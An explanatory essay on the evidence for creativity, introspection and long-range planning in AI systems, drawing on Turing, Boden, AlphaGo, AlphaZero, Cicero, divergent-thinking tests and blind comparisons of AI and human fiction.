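# Whether AI Systems Could Be Creative, Self-Reflective and Capable of Long-Range Planning, and What Evidence Bears on It

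## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Creativity, self-reflection and long-range planning are abilities that many people have thought no machine could have. Researchers now look for them in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and disagree about what they have found. The dispute is much older than these systems. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed some of the things that people said a machine would never do. Three of them come close to these abilities: "do something really new", "be the subject of its own thought" and "have initiative".

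Turing noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had met, each of which could do only one narrow job. He answered the claim about self-directed thought by arguing that a machine can be its own subject matter in the same sense that an equation is the subject matter of a machine solving it. For example, a machine can help to write its own programs or predict the effect of a change in its own structure. This is a modest reading of "self-directed thought", and much recent research is about whether machines satisfy a stronger one.

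His replies to the list do not address initiative separately. It is also the loosest fit of the three, because a person with initiative starts things unprompted, whereas most experiments on planning give the machine a goal and record what it does. Such experiments can measure the planning part of initiative, but not whether a machine would ever choose the goal itself.

### Lovelace's objection

The doubt that a machine can produce anything new goes back to the 1840s. Charles Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician, had designed a mechanical computer called the Analytical Engine but never completed it. His friend Ada Lovelace published notes on the design, in which she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers: "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." She wrote that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and that it could follow a mathematical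 analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

Lovelace's objection concerns where the idea comes from, and so who deserves the credit. She did not mean that the Engine's output would always be foreseeable. Elsewhere in the notes she allowed that someone might invent an arbitrary law for a series and use the Engine to compute numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.

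Turing thought her remark reasonable for its time, since nothing she had seen gave her reason to think that machines could originate anything. He then gave two replies to the general claim that they cannot. He wrote that nobody can be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", and that machines often surprised him.

Turing's stronger point in his reply about surprise is that people tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Working out consequences can be an achievement, and it is most of the achievement in mathematics. Surprise itself seems weaker as evidence, because it depends on the observer. Turing admitted that machines often surprised him because he had calculated in a hurry and got his expectations wrong.

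The reply about teaching is stronger now that language models learn from human writing. If learning from others ruled out originality, people could not be original either. This does not show that any machine is original, so the question becomes how much a given result adds to what the machine learned.

### Language models and agents

Lovelace had in mind a machine that carries out instructions a person has written. Nobody writes out the rules that a language model follows. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and its developers tune those numbers by training it to predict text. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe the procedure. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, so that the probability of a whole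 text is a product:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The program writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. After the first stage of training, developers usually train the model further, rewarding answers that people prefer or that turn out to be correct. The common description of a language model as a predictor of human text therefore fits the first stage better than the second.

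Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. The numbers tuned in training stay fixed during a conversation, but activations change with every token, so they are the closest thing a model has to a present state. The context window is the amount of text the model can process at once, including its own earlier output. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token unless another program puts it back in.

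A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Because each token depends on the ones before it, this writing can change the answer, and often improves it. But it is still output, and may not accurately describe the model's underlying computation. Models can misdescribe the methods they use even for calculations, as Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic.

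An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as email, a browser or a bank account, and receives the results. In each round of a loop, a program gives the model its instructions, a summary of what has happened so far and the latest result. The model writes some reasoning and a command, and the program runs the command and returns the result. Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish agents from workflows, in which a developer has divided the task into fixed steps. The difference matters for assigning credit because the developer does much of the planning in a workflow.

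### Creativity

Psychologists mostly define creativity as the production of something both new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) reports that this is so widely accepted among them that it is called "the standard definition". The definition requires value because novelty alone is easy to produce, for example by typing random letters. Psychologists still have no agreed way to measure creativity, and Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* describes how hard it has been to turn the definition into a scoring rule.

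In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton did not take it from Leibniz. For people, the personal sense is usually the interesting one. It is awkward to apply to language models because they train on a large part of the web, and something very like a model's "new" idea may be on a page that nobody remembers. Historical novelty is safer evidence for models, since an idea that no one has had before cannot have come ready-made from the training text.

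Boden adds that a creative idea must be surprising, and she sorts creativity by how the surprise comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity searches an accepted style or set of rules for ideas it already allows. Her example is Dickens, who described Scrooge by putting seven adjectives before "sinner", which English grammar had always permitted. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key, which allowed music that the old rules had excluded.

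In an article for IAI, Boden argued that transformational creativity is easier for computers than one might expect. Programs that alter their own rules at random have existed for decades, as have programs that combine ideas. They lacked a way to tell which results were worth keeping, and often a person chose. So it is always worth finding out who or what selected the results. Rules provide a check on results in games and proofs, but not in fiction.

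Franceschelli and Musolesi are more doubtful about transformation. They argue that agents built on language models can achieve combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity, because even a new tool that an agent invents for itself comes from a probabilistic model of what people have already written. They say they would change their view if an agent produced a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style or a novel non-Euclidean geometry. They wrote this in April 2026, before that year's main mathematical results.

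### Self-reflection

A system can state a truth about itself without examining itself. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it was trained to, much as a person may know their blood group from a card. For a system to detect and report its present state, that state must cause the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report.

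Lindsey sets four conditions for a report of this sort:

- It is accurate.
- It is grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes.
- The influence is internal. A model that rereads its own strange output and concludes that something is wrong with it has not introspected.
- The report draws on a representation of the state as a state, and does not just translate the state into words.

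To illustrate the last condition, suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because the stimulation forces it to. The answer is true, but the model did not register anything about itself before the final word. It lacked what philosophers call a second-order representation, which is an internal state that represents another internal state rather than the world. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence that models have such representations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reports that models can detect this kind of interference, but it states explicitly that none of its results require second-order representations.

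Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less strict, "lightweight" definition, on which an accurate report of an internal state counts as introspection if a causal process links the two. They apply it to a model that inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, from text it had just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that anyone else could have drawn the same conclusion from the same text. It requires privileged access, meaning that the system must learn about its state more reliably than an outsider could by any method that uses no more computation.

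The objection is good if the aim is to find out whether models have a source of information about themselves that their users lack. It also suggests a clear experiment, which is to give an outsider the same evidence and compare the outsider's scores with the model's. The lightweight definition is still useful for the more limited purpose of distinguishing reports that depend on the model's state from recitation.

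### Long-range planning

Long-range planning means choosing present actions for their effect on a distant goal, and revising them as results arrive. People easily confuse it with persistence, but a task calls for planning when its late outcomes depend on early choices, whatever its length. Translating a thousand-page manual is a long task that needs little planning, because a clumsy sentence on page 3 does little harm to page 900, and a system that translates one page well can do the same for the rest. A chess problem may last only three moves but still require planning, because a wrong first move can lose it.

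A new business has both features. Money spent on stock in the first month is not available for rent in the sixth, and a discount given to one customer leads others to expect the same. The harm from a mistake may not appear for weeks. A test of planning therefore needs early decisions with delayed consequences, and enough feedback for the system to change course. A high score on a long series of separate jobs would show stamina and reliability, but not the ability to plan.

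### Result, process and word

In every case, we need to ask whether the system achieved the result, what process it used, and whether the word "creative", "self-reflective" or "planning" requires anything beyond that result and process.

Behavioural evidence, which comes from what a system does, is usually enough to judge the result. A mathematician can check a proof and an accountant can count the takings without knowing anything about neural networks. Behavioural evidence is a poorer guide to process, because very different processes can produce the same output. A model might compose a fine story or reproduce one from its training text. To study process, researchers use mechanistic evidence, which comes from the internal computation. They typically change something inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found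 that interventions on particular components affected whether a model reported a disturbance in its activations, and where it located the disturbance. Mechanistic evidence is also limited, because even a complete map of the computation behind a poem would not show that the poem was worth reading.

Evidence about what a system does and evidence about how it does it overlap in places. If a model predicts its own answers better than an observer with the same information, its behaviour alone rules out the explanation that it uses only that information. Self-reports are a special case because checking one requires some independent knowledge of the state it describes. Lindsey got this knowledge by planting a known concept in the model's activations before asking the model about it.

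No experiment of either sort settles what "creative" requires. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) called the question of whether computers could "really" be creative a philosophical one with no clear answer. Paul and Stokes hold in *Attributing Creativity* that something is creative only if the right sort of process produced it. A captivating arrangement of stones on a beach, for example, stops looking creative once one learns that the waves made it. Several philosophers hold that the process must express someone's agency, because calling something creative praises whoever made it. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had gone further in a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes. He said that a machine must write a sonnet out of felt emotion and "know that it had written it". John Searle's Chinese room argument holds that what machines lack is understanding. The Lovelace Test, a later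 proposal, requires output that the machine's designers cannot explain.

Turing saw a difficulty with demands like Jefferson's. When he described how a machine could do one of the supposedly impossible things, people dismissed the method, whatever it was, as "really rather base". A critic can reasonably say that the process matters, but then has to say which processes would qualify, because otherwise any explanation of how a machine did something will count as proof that it did not really do it.

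## AlphaGo's move 37 and originality within fixed rules

The best-known example of apparent machine creativity comes from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo was not a language model and could only play Go. This makes it a fairly simple case, because the game has exact rules and the developers published how the program chose its moves.

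In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no computer can work through them all.

### The second game

On 10 March, in the second game, AlphaGo placed the 37th stone on the fifth line from the edge. The philosopher Halina (2021) explains in *Insightful artificial intelligence* that a Go proverb recommends the fourth line for influence and the third for territory, so the move went against standard advice. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) recorded that AlphaGo's play that day surprised the expert commentators. Bailey (2017) recalls in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that they were shocked at first, then used words like "beautiful" and "creative", and that Lee took 15 minutes to reply.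 AlphaGo won the game.

Google used AlphaGo's model of human play to put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This number measures only how unusual the move was, and terrible moves are unusual too. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, had the same odds.

The win is also weak evidence that move 37 was good. One of AlphaGo's researchers told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard to say which moves decide a game of Go. Better evidence comes from what professionals later learned from AlphaGo's games.

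### How the program chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol was stronger but had the same main parts: a policy network, a value network and a tree search.

The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. The developers trained it on 30 million positions from games between people, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then made a copy and had it play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it to favour moves that led to wins. The adjusted copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

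The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself. The developers used separate games because the network had memorised results in an earlier attempt that used many positions from each game.

Tree search combines the two networks by simulating possible continuations. Each simulation has four steps:

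1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The policy network gives a probability to each move available there.
3. The program evaluates the position with the value network, and also by playing quickly to the end of the game and seeing who wins. It averages the two results.
4. It uses this average to update its record for every move on the path.

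To decide which move is most promising, the program gives each one a score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). P is the probability the policy network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates as likely or that the search has rarely tried. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

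Suppose there are three candidate moves and c is 1. Moves A and B are conventional, and the policy network gives move C a probability of only 1%. For the first 235 simulations the search never tries C. The record is then as follows:

| Move | Probability (P) | Times tried (n) | Average result (Q) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 202 | 0.10 | 0.0529 | 0.1529 |
| B | 0.29 | 33 | 0.02 | 0.1308 | 0.1508 |
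| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 (untried) | 0.1533 | 0.1533 |

C's bonus has grown slowly as N has grown, and C now has the highest score, so the next simulation tries it. Suppose the result is 0.40 and later simulations of C keep its average about the same. C's score then stays above 0.40, while the scores of A and B stay below 0.30 through the first 1,000 simulations. If the search stops there, it has tried A 202 times, B 33 times and C 765 times, so the program plays C.

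A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is much harder to find. With the same settings, the search would need about a million simulations before it tried the move. It would need fewer if the exploration constant were larger or the conventional moves looked worse.

AlphaGo's search took its move probabilities from the network that imitated people, even though the copy trained by self-play was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the imitator worked better in this role, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. So AlphaGo took many of its suggestions from human play and judged them using what it had learned from playing itself.

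### What kind of originality it was

Move 37 was new to professional practice and surprised experts. The case for its value rests partly on AlphaGo's wider influence. Halina reports that AlphaGo's games radically changed how people think about Go strategy. AlphaGo often left a standard sequence of moves before professionals would have considered it finished, and it sometimes played repeatedly along the second line, which a proverb calls "the route to defeat".

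Move 37 fits most naturally into exploratory creativity, one of Boden's three kinds. The rules of Go had always allowed a stone on that point, and AlphaGo's developers had supplied both the rules and the goal. Under the proposal that a machine should invent a game as good as Go, the machine would have to come up with the rules and the goal itself.

Halina makes a case for transformational creativity instead. Boden defines a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. On that definition, the space of Go includes its proverbs and standard sequences as well as its rules, and AlphaGo overturned some of those proverbs and sequences. Halina's case seems right about the effect on human players. But AlphaGo had no proverb to reject, only a low probability for the move that its search could outweigh, and people drew the general lessons from its games. Its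 exploration transformed how people play, which is a weaker claim than that the program transformed its own way of thinking.

AlphaGo picked out its own good ideas, which Boden found many earlier programs could not do. It could learn to do this because every game of Go ends with a winner.

### Whether the search was insight

Psychologists test birds for insight by hanging food from a perch on a string too long to pull up in one go. Some ravens solve this on the first trial by pulling up a length of string, standing on it and pulling again. Researchers who call this insight suppose that the bird ran through the steps in its head before acting.

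Halina argues that tree search does the same job. The program tries out a move internally and can reject it without ever having played it in a real game. The search is also selective. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did in its match against Garry Kasparov.

However, insight in animals is also supposed to draw on general knowledge of how things work, and Halina thinks the comparison fails on this point. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners gets extra points. A human player can usually adapt once told the rule, but AlphaGo could not play the variant successfully. She concludes that AlphaGo had one important component of insight but lacked the other, general knowledge.

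One could also object, largely correctly, that AlphaGo had no idea its move was remarkable. Its inputs described only the board, so it had no information about the history of Go or the people watching. It could calculate that a human was unlikely to play the move, but the search used that probability only as a weight. Nothing in the program marked an improbable move with a good result as a discovery.

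How much this objection matters depends on what creativity requires. Jefferson thought a machine should not only write a sonnet but know that it had written it, and AlphaGo fails any such requirement. If creativity requires only the ability to find new ideas and tell good ones from bad, AlphaGo had that ability within Go. The objection is therefore better evidence that AlphaGo lacked self-reflection than that it lacked originality.

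### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A single strange move could be a lucky result of calculation, with no general idea behind it. Researchers later looked for general ideas in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network still encoded many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

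They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines from the same search. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of numbers v, with as small a total size as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

v is meant to capture a concept that is more present throughout the good plan than the bad one. Many such concepts are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder by keeping only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

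Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

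In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero took a seemingly pointless detour to the same square. It first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so four moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

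The results suggest that some of what AlphaZero learned was general enough for people to apply to new positions. Schut and colleagues themselves say the results are only a proof of concept. Four grandmasters is a very small sample, and they may partly have learned to look for odd moves in general. A comparison group that studied equally strange solutions unrelated to the concepts would have helped to test this possibility. Some of the concepts also remain unclear, since the researchers could describe them only roughly.

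### Cicero and plans that depend on other people

In Go, a good move works whether or not the opponent understands it, but many real plans work only if other people cooperate. Meta's 2022 program Cicero dealt with this problem in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing binds them to their promises.

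Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why AlphaGo's kind of training is not enough for Diplomacy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can in principle become unbeatable by playing against itself. In a game with allies, it may instead learn to play in ways that people find baffling. An earlier program of theirs was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly with several human players, even without conversation. A Diplomacy player who made a move as strange as move 37 could lose an ally.

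Cicero therefore had a planning program that predicted what people would do. It assumed that each player i would choose a strategy πᵢ to maximise

expected value of πᵢ − λ × D(πᵢ, τᵢ)

where τᵢ is a prediction of how a human would play, given the board and the conversation so far, and D measures how far the strategy departs from it. A large λ makes the predicted player behave like a typical human, and a small one makes them pursue their own advantage more closely. Cicero then chose a good reply to these predictions.

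A language model wrote Cicero's messages, and the researchers connected it to the planner through "intents". An intent was a set of moves for Cicero and the player it was writing to. For the current turn, it paired the move Cicero planned to make with a move that would help Cicero and that the other player might accept. If the intent was to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, for example, the model might ask Italy for that support. The planner revised the intents whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

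To train the model to follow intents, the researchers labelled messages from human games with the moves each message seemed to propose. Experts judged 93% of the model's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the state of the game but not the intent. Further filters blocked many messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much to an enemy.

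Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people who had not been told that a program was in their game. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the people. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, which probably helped hide its mistakes.

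This was good evidence that a machine could coordinate a plan with people through conversation, but weaker evidence of long-range planning. Bakhtin and colleagues note that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player later in the game. The researchers themselves also designed the division of labour, in which a separate program did the strategic planning and the language model put the plan into words.

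## Creativity tests and fiction, with people as the comparison

Most creative work, unlike a game of Go, has no winner, but psychologists have devised tests to score creative thinking in people. Researchers have been giving the same tests to language models since at least 2023. Models often match or beat the average person and rarely match the best people, though it is less clear what their scores mean.

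### How psychologists score creative thinking

Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas for a problem with no single right answer. The simplest to score is the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*. Participants name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words and looks each one up in GloVe, a system that turns words into vectors (long lists of numbers) according to the company they keep in billions of web pages. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. The score is the average distance between the words, over all 21 pairs:

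score = 100 × (1/21) × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors of two words, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. One participant's list was bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes and tree. These are the distances, already multiplied by 100:

| | bag | bee | burger | feast | office | shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 77 | | | | | |
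| burger | 74 | 76 | | | | |
| feast | 85 | 77 | 61 | | | |
| office | 81 | 90 | 86 | 92 | | |
| shoes | 50 | 86 | 86 | 89 | 79 | |
| tree | 73 | 59 | 86 | 73 | 78 | 80 |

The 21 numbers add up to 1,638, so the score is 1,638 ÷ 21 = 78, which is about average. The pair "bag" and "shoes" lowered the score most. A list of body parts scored 50, and a list that included "hippo", "machinery" and "violin" scored 95.

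In the older Alternate Uses Task (AUT), people think of unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick or a paper clip. Raters count the uses and the categories they fall into, and often score originality by how rare each use is among everyone's answers. An idea's score therefore depends on who else took the test and when. Olson and colleagues point out that using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone was once a rare answer and is now one of the most common. Other researchers have experts or ordinary readers rate each idea, or use a language model to estimate the rating a person would give.

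In people, scores on the two tests are moderately correlated. Olson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between DAT scores and originality on the AUT, or 0.50 among the participants who had followed the instructions most closely (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Neither test covers all of creativity, and *About the task*, a page on the DAT's website, describes the DAT as measuring "only a sliver" of the creative process.

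### How models compare with people

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the DAT. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using 100,000 people and 500 lists from each model, with models released up to June 2025. Several leading models beat the average person, but the top half of people had a higher average than any model, and the top tenth averaged higher still.

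The comparison with the top tenth is somewhat unfair to the models. The people in that group were selected for scoring well on the same test, usually with some luck, while a model's score is its average over 500 attempts. When Olson and colleagues tested people twice, two weeks apart, the two scores correlated at 0.73. Someone who scored 10 points above average the first time would therefore probably score about 7 points above average the second time, so a retest would narrow the gap between the top tenth and the models.

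In *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave both tests to 14 models in early 2025. On the DAT, the average response scored higher than 60% of people. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and an early version of Grok scored higher than about 80%, while a small DeepSeek model scored higher than only 23%. On the AUT, every model did better than the average person, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the level of the top tenth of people.

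They found no sign that scores had risen since 2023. GPT-4o averaged 77.3 on the DAT, while GPT-4 averaged 84.6 in an earlier study. On the AUT, originality was slightly higher than GPT-4's in 2023, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is fairly weak evidence that scores have peaked, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models and the AUT comparison used only five objects.

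Their finding that a model's scores vary between runs is firmer. They ran each model 100 times on the DAT with the same prompt, and nearly all of the models produced some lists that were worse than the average person's and some that were much better. Even GPT-4.5, one of the steadier models, fell below the human average 6 times in 100. A study that tests a model only once or twice could easily overestimate or underestimate its ability.

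*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has the newest results. It compared 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.6, with 26,585 people, who averaged 80.9 on the DAT. Larger models tended to score higher, but the gains shrank with size. The paper plots the models' scores without listing them, but its regression coefficients imply averages of about 83.5 for Kimi 2.6, 79 for the two Claude models together, and 77 for the five OpenAI models, some of them older. So models that are far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming still score close to the average person at naming unrelated words.

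The same researchers also had the models write plot summaries for 250 films and measured how widely the words in each summary ranged in meaning. The gains shrank with size here too. But the films were real, so a model may have remembered a plot instead of inventing one.

### Whether the scores measure creativity in a model

Olson and colleagues validated the DAT on people, showing that those who name unrelated words also tend to do well on other creative tasks. The same may not be true of a system that arrives at its words in a different way.

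In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) compared the scores of AI models with those of nouns drawn at random from a large dictionary database. They replaced GloVe with a scoring system that is less inflated by rare words. No family of models scored higher than the random nouns at any setting. Since drawing words at random involves no creativity, a high score cannot by itself be evidence of creativity.

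The test can still work for people because they find it hard to be random. Someone who has just written "bee" will tend to think of "honey" or "tree", and has to resist writing them. A random draw has no such associations to overcome, but language models do. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that every model scored lower when asked for any ten words than when asked for ten different ones. This is good evidence against the suggestion that models score well only by being random. But it shows only that models can follow the instruction, and no one has tested whether this skill is linked to other kinds of creativity in models.

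Nakajima and colleagues propose a version of the test with a cue word. The scoring rewards words that are far from each other but still related to the cue, so random lists do badly. For the cue "unity", one of Google's models gave a list that included "fragmentation", "coalition" and "inclusion". Smaller models often did best, while more advanced ones kept closer to the cue and varied less. Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models did better on the original test, at least up to a point. If a small change in the task can reverse the ranking, neither version is a reliable measure of creativity in general.

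Another problem with the AUT is that a model can produce as many ideas as anyone requests, at any length, as Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*. Counting ideas therefore tells us almost nothing about a model, though it tells us something about a person's effort and imagination.

The tests may also have been in the models' training data. Haase and colleagues suspect that this has inflated scores on the AUT, the more widely used of the two. When they named the DAT in the prompt, the models' average rose from the 53rd percentile to the 60th, which suggests that some models' training data included information about the test. But newer models were probably trained on more discussion of the DAT than GPT-4 was, and their scores have not clearly improved. Exposure is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for high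 scores on the DAT.

Another reply is to write new questions. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2025) compared 24 models with 24 students at inventing words and metaphors, such as a new name for angry small dogs (one answer was "fur missiles"). The models averaged 0.52 out of 1 and the students 0.48. But the students were not native speakers of English, and the researchers scored the answers with a tool that relies on GPT-4.

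A tool of this kind could favour text that resembles its own. Its developers checked its scores against human ratings and found close agreement, but a scorer can agree with people about human answers and still score machine answers too highly. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also found that language models used as judges matched human ratings less well on responses that people disagreed about, which are common in creative work. The DAT is less exposed to this bias, because GloVe compares single words and cannot respond to writing style.

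### Good answers that resemble one another

The DAT only compares words within the same list, so a model could get an excellent average by submitting the same excellent list every time. Some models come fairly close to this. In the lists that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues collected, GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" more than 90% of the time and GPT-4 used "microscope" 70% of the time. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4%.

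This compares one model with 100,000 different people, and a single person who took the test 500 times would repeat words too. That makes the repetition weaker evidence about the model's ability. This limitation matters less for the effect on culture, because millions of people now take suggestions from the same few models.

Jiang and colleagues looked for similarity among responses to more ordinary requests. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They describe 25 of the models in detail. They converted each response to a vector and measured similarity by the cosine between vectors. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with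 averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar such responses should be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with responses to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this standard is far too easy, since any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. They looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

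Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may only be reflecting human habits. Nobody has yet collected a good set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot, but they suspected that most of the answers they paid people to write came from language models.

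Rewording the request helped somewhat. When models were told to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable responses to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

According to Haase and colleagues, Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that stories written with ChatGPT's help were more alike than stories people wrote on their own. Doshi and Hauser concluded that AI made individual writers more creative but reduced the variety of their work as a group. Each writer could therefore have a good reason to use the model even if readers end up with less variety.

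### Blind comparisons of fiction

Fiction avoids some of the problems with the tests, because people can judge the writing directly without knowing who wrote it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers trained in leading American graduate programmes to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same instructions. Readers saw a human excerpt and a machine excerpt side by side and chose the better one. The readers were 28 experts, drawn from the same group as the writers (though nobody judged their own work), and 516 college-educated general readers.

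In a second stage, the researchers trained ChatGPT further for 30 of the authors, each time on one author's complete works. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine's excerpt. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the shares for the retrained model, and the shares for the prompted models were calculated from the odds ratios in their paper.

| Readers | Judging | Prompted models | Model trained on the author's books |
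|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Match to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert | Quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General | Match to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General | Quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

Expert readers clearly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, while general readers slightly preferred the models'. After the models had extra training, both groups preferred the models' writing. The experts' judgement of quality deserves more weight because they agreed with each other fairly well, while the general readers agreed little more than they would by chance.

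The extra training seems to have worked partly by removing the model's habits. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of those from the retrained model. Before the retraining, expert readers tended to dislike the excerpts that the detector was most confident were written by AI, and clichés explained about a sixth of this effect. After the retraining, clichés explained almost none of it. This suggests that much of what experts disliked was a default style that developers had trained into the model, rather than a limit on what it could write.

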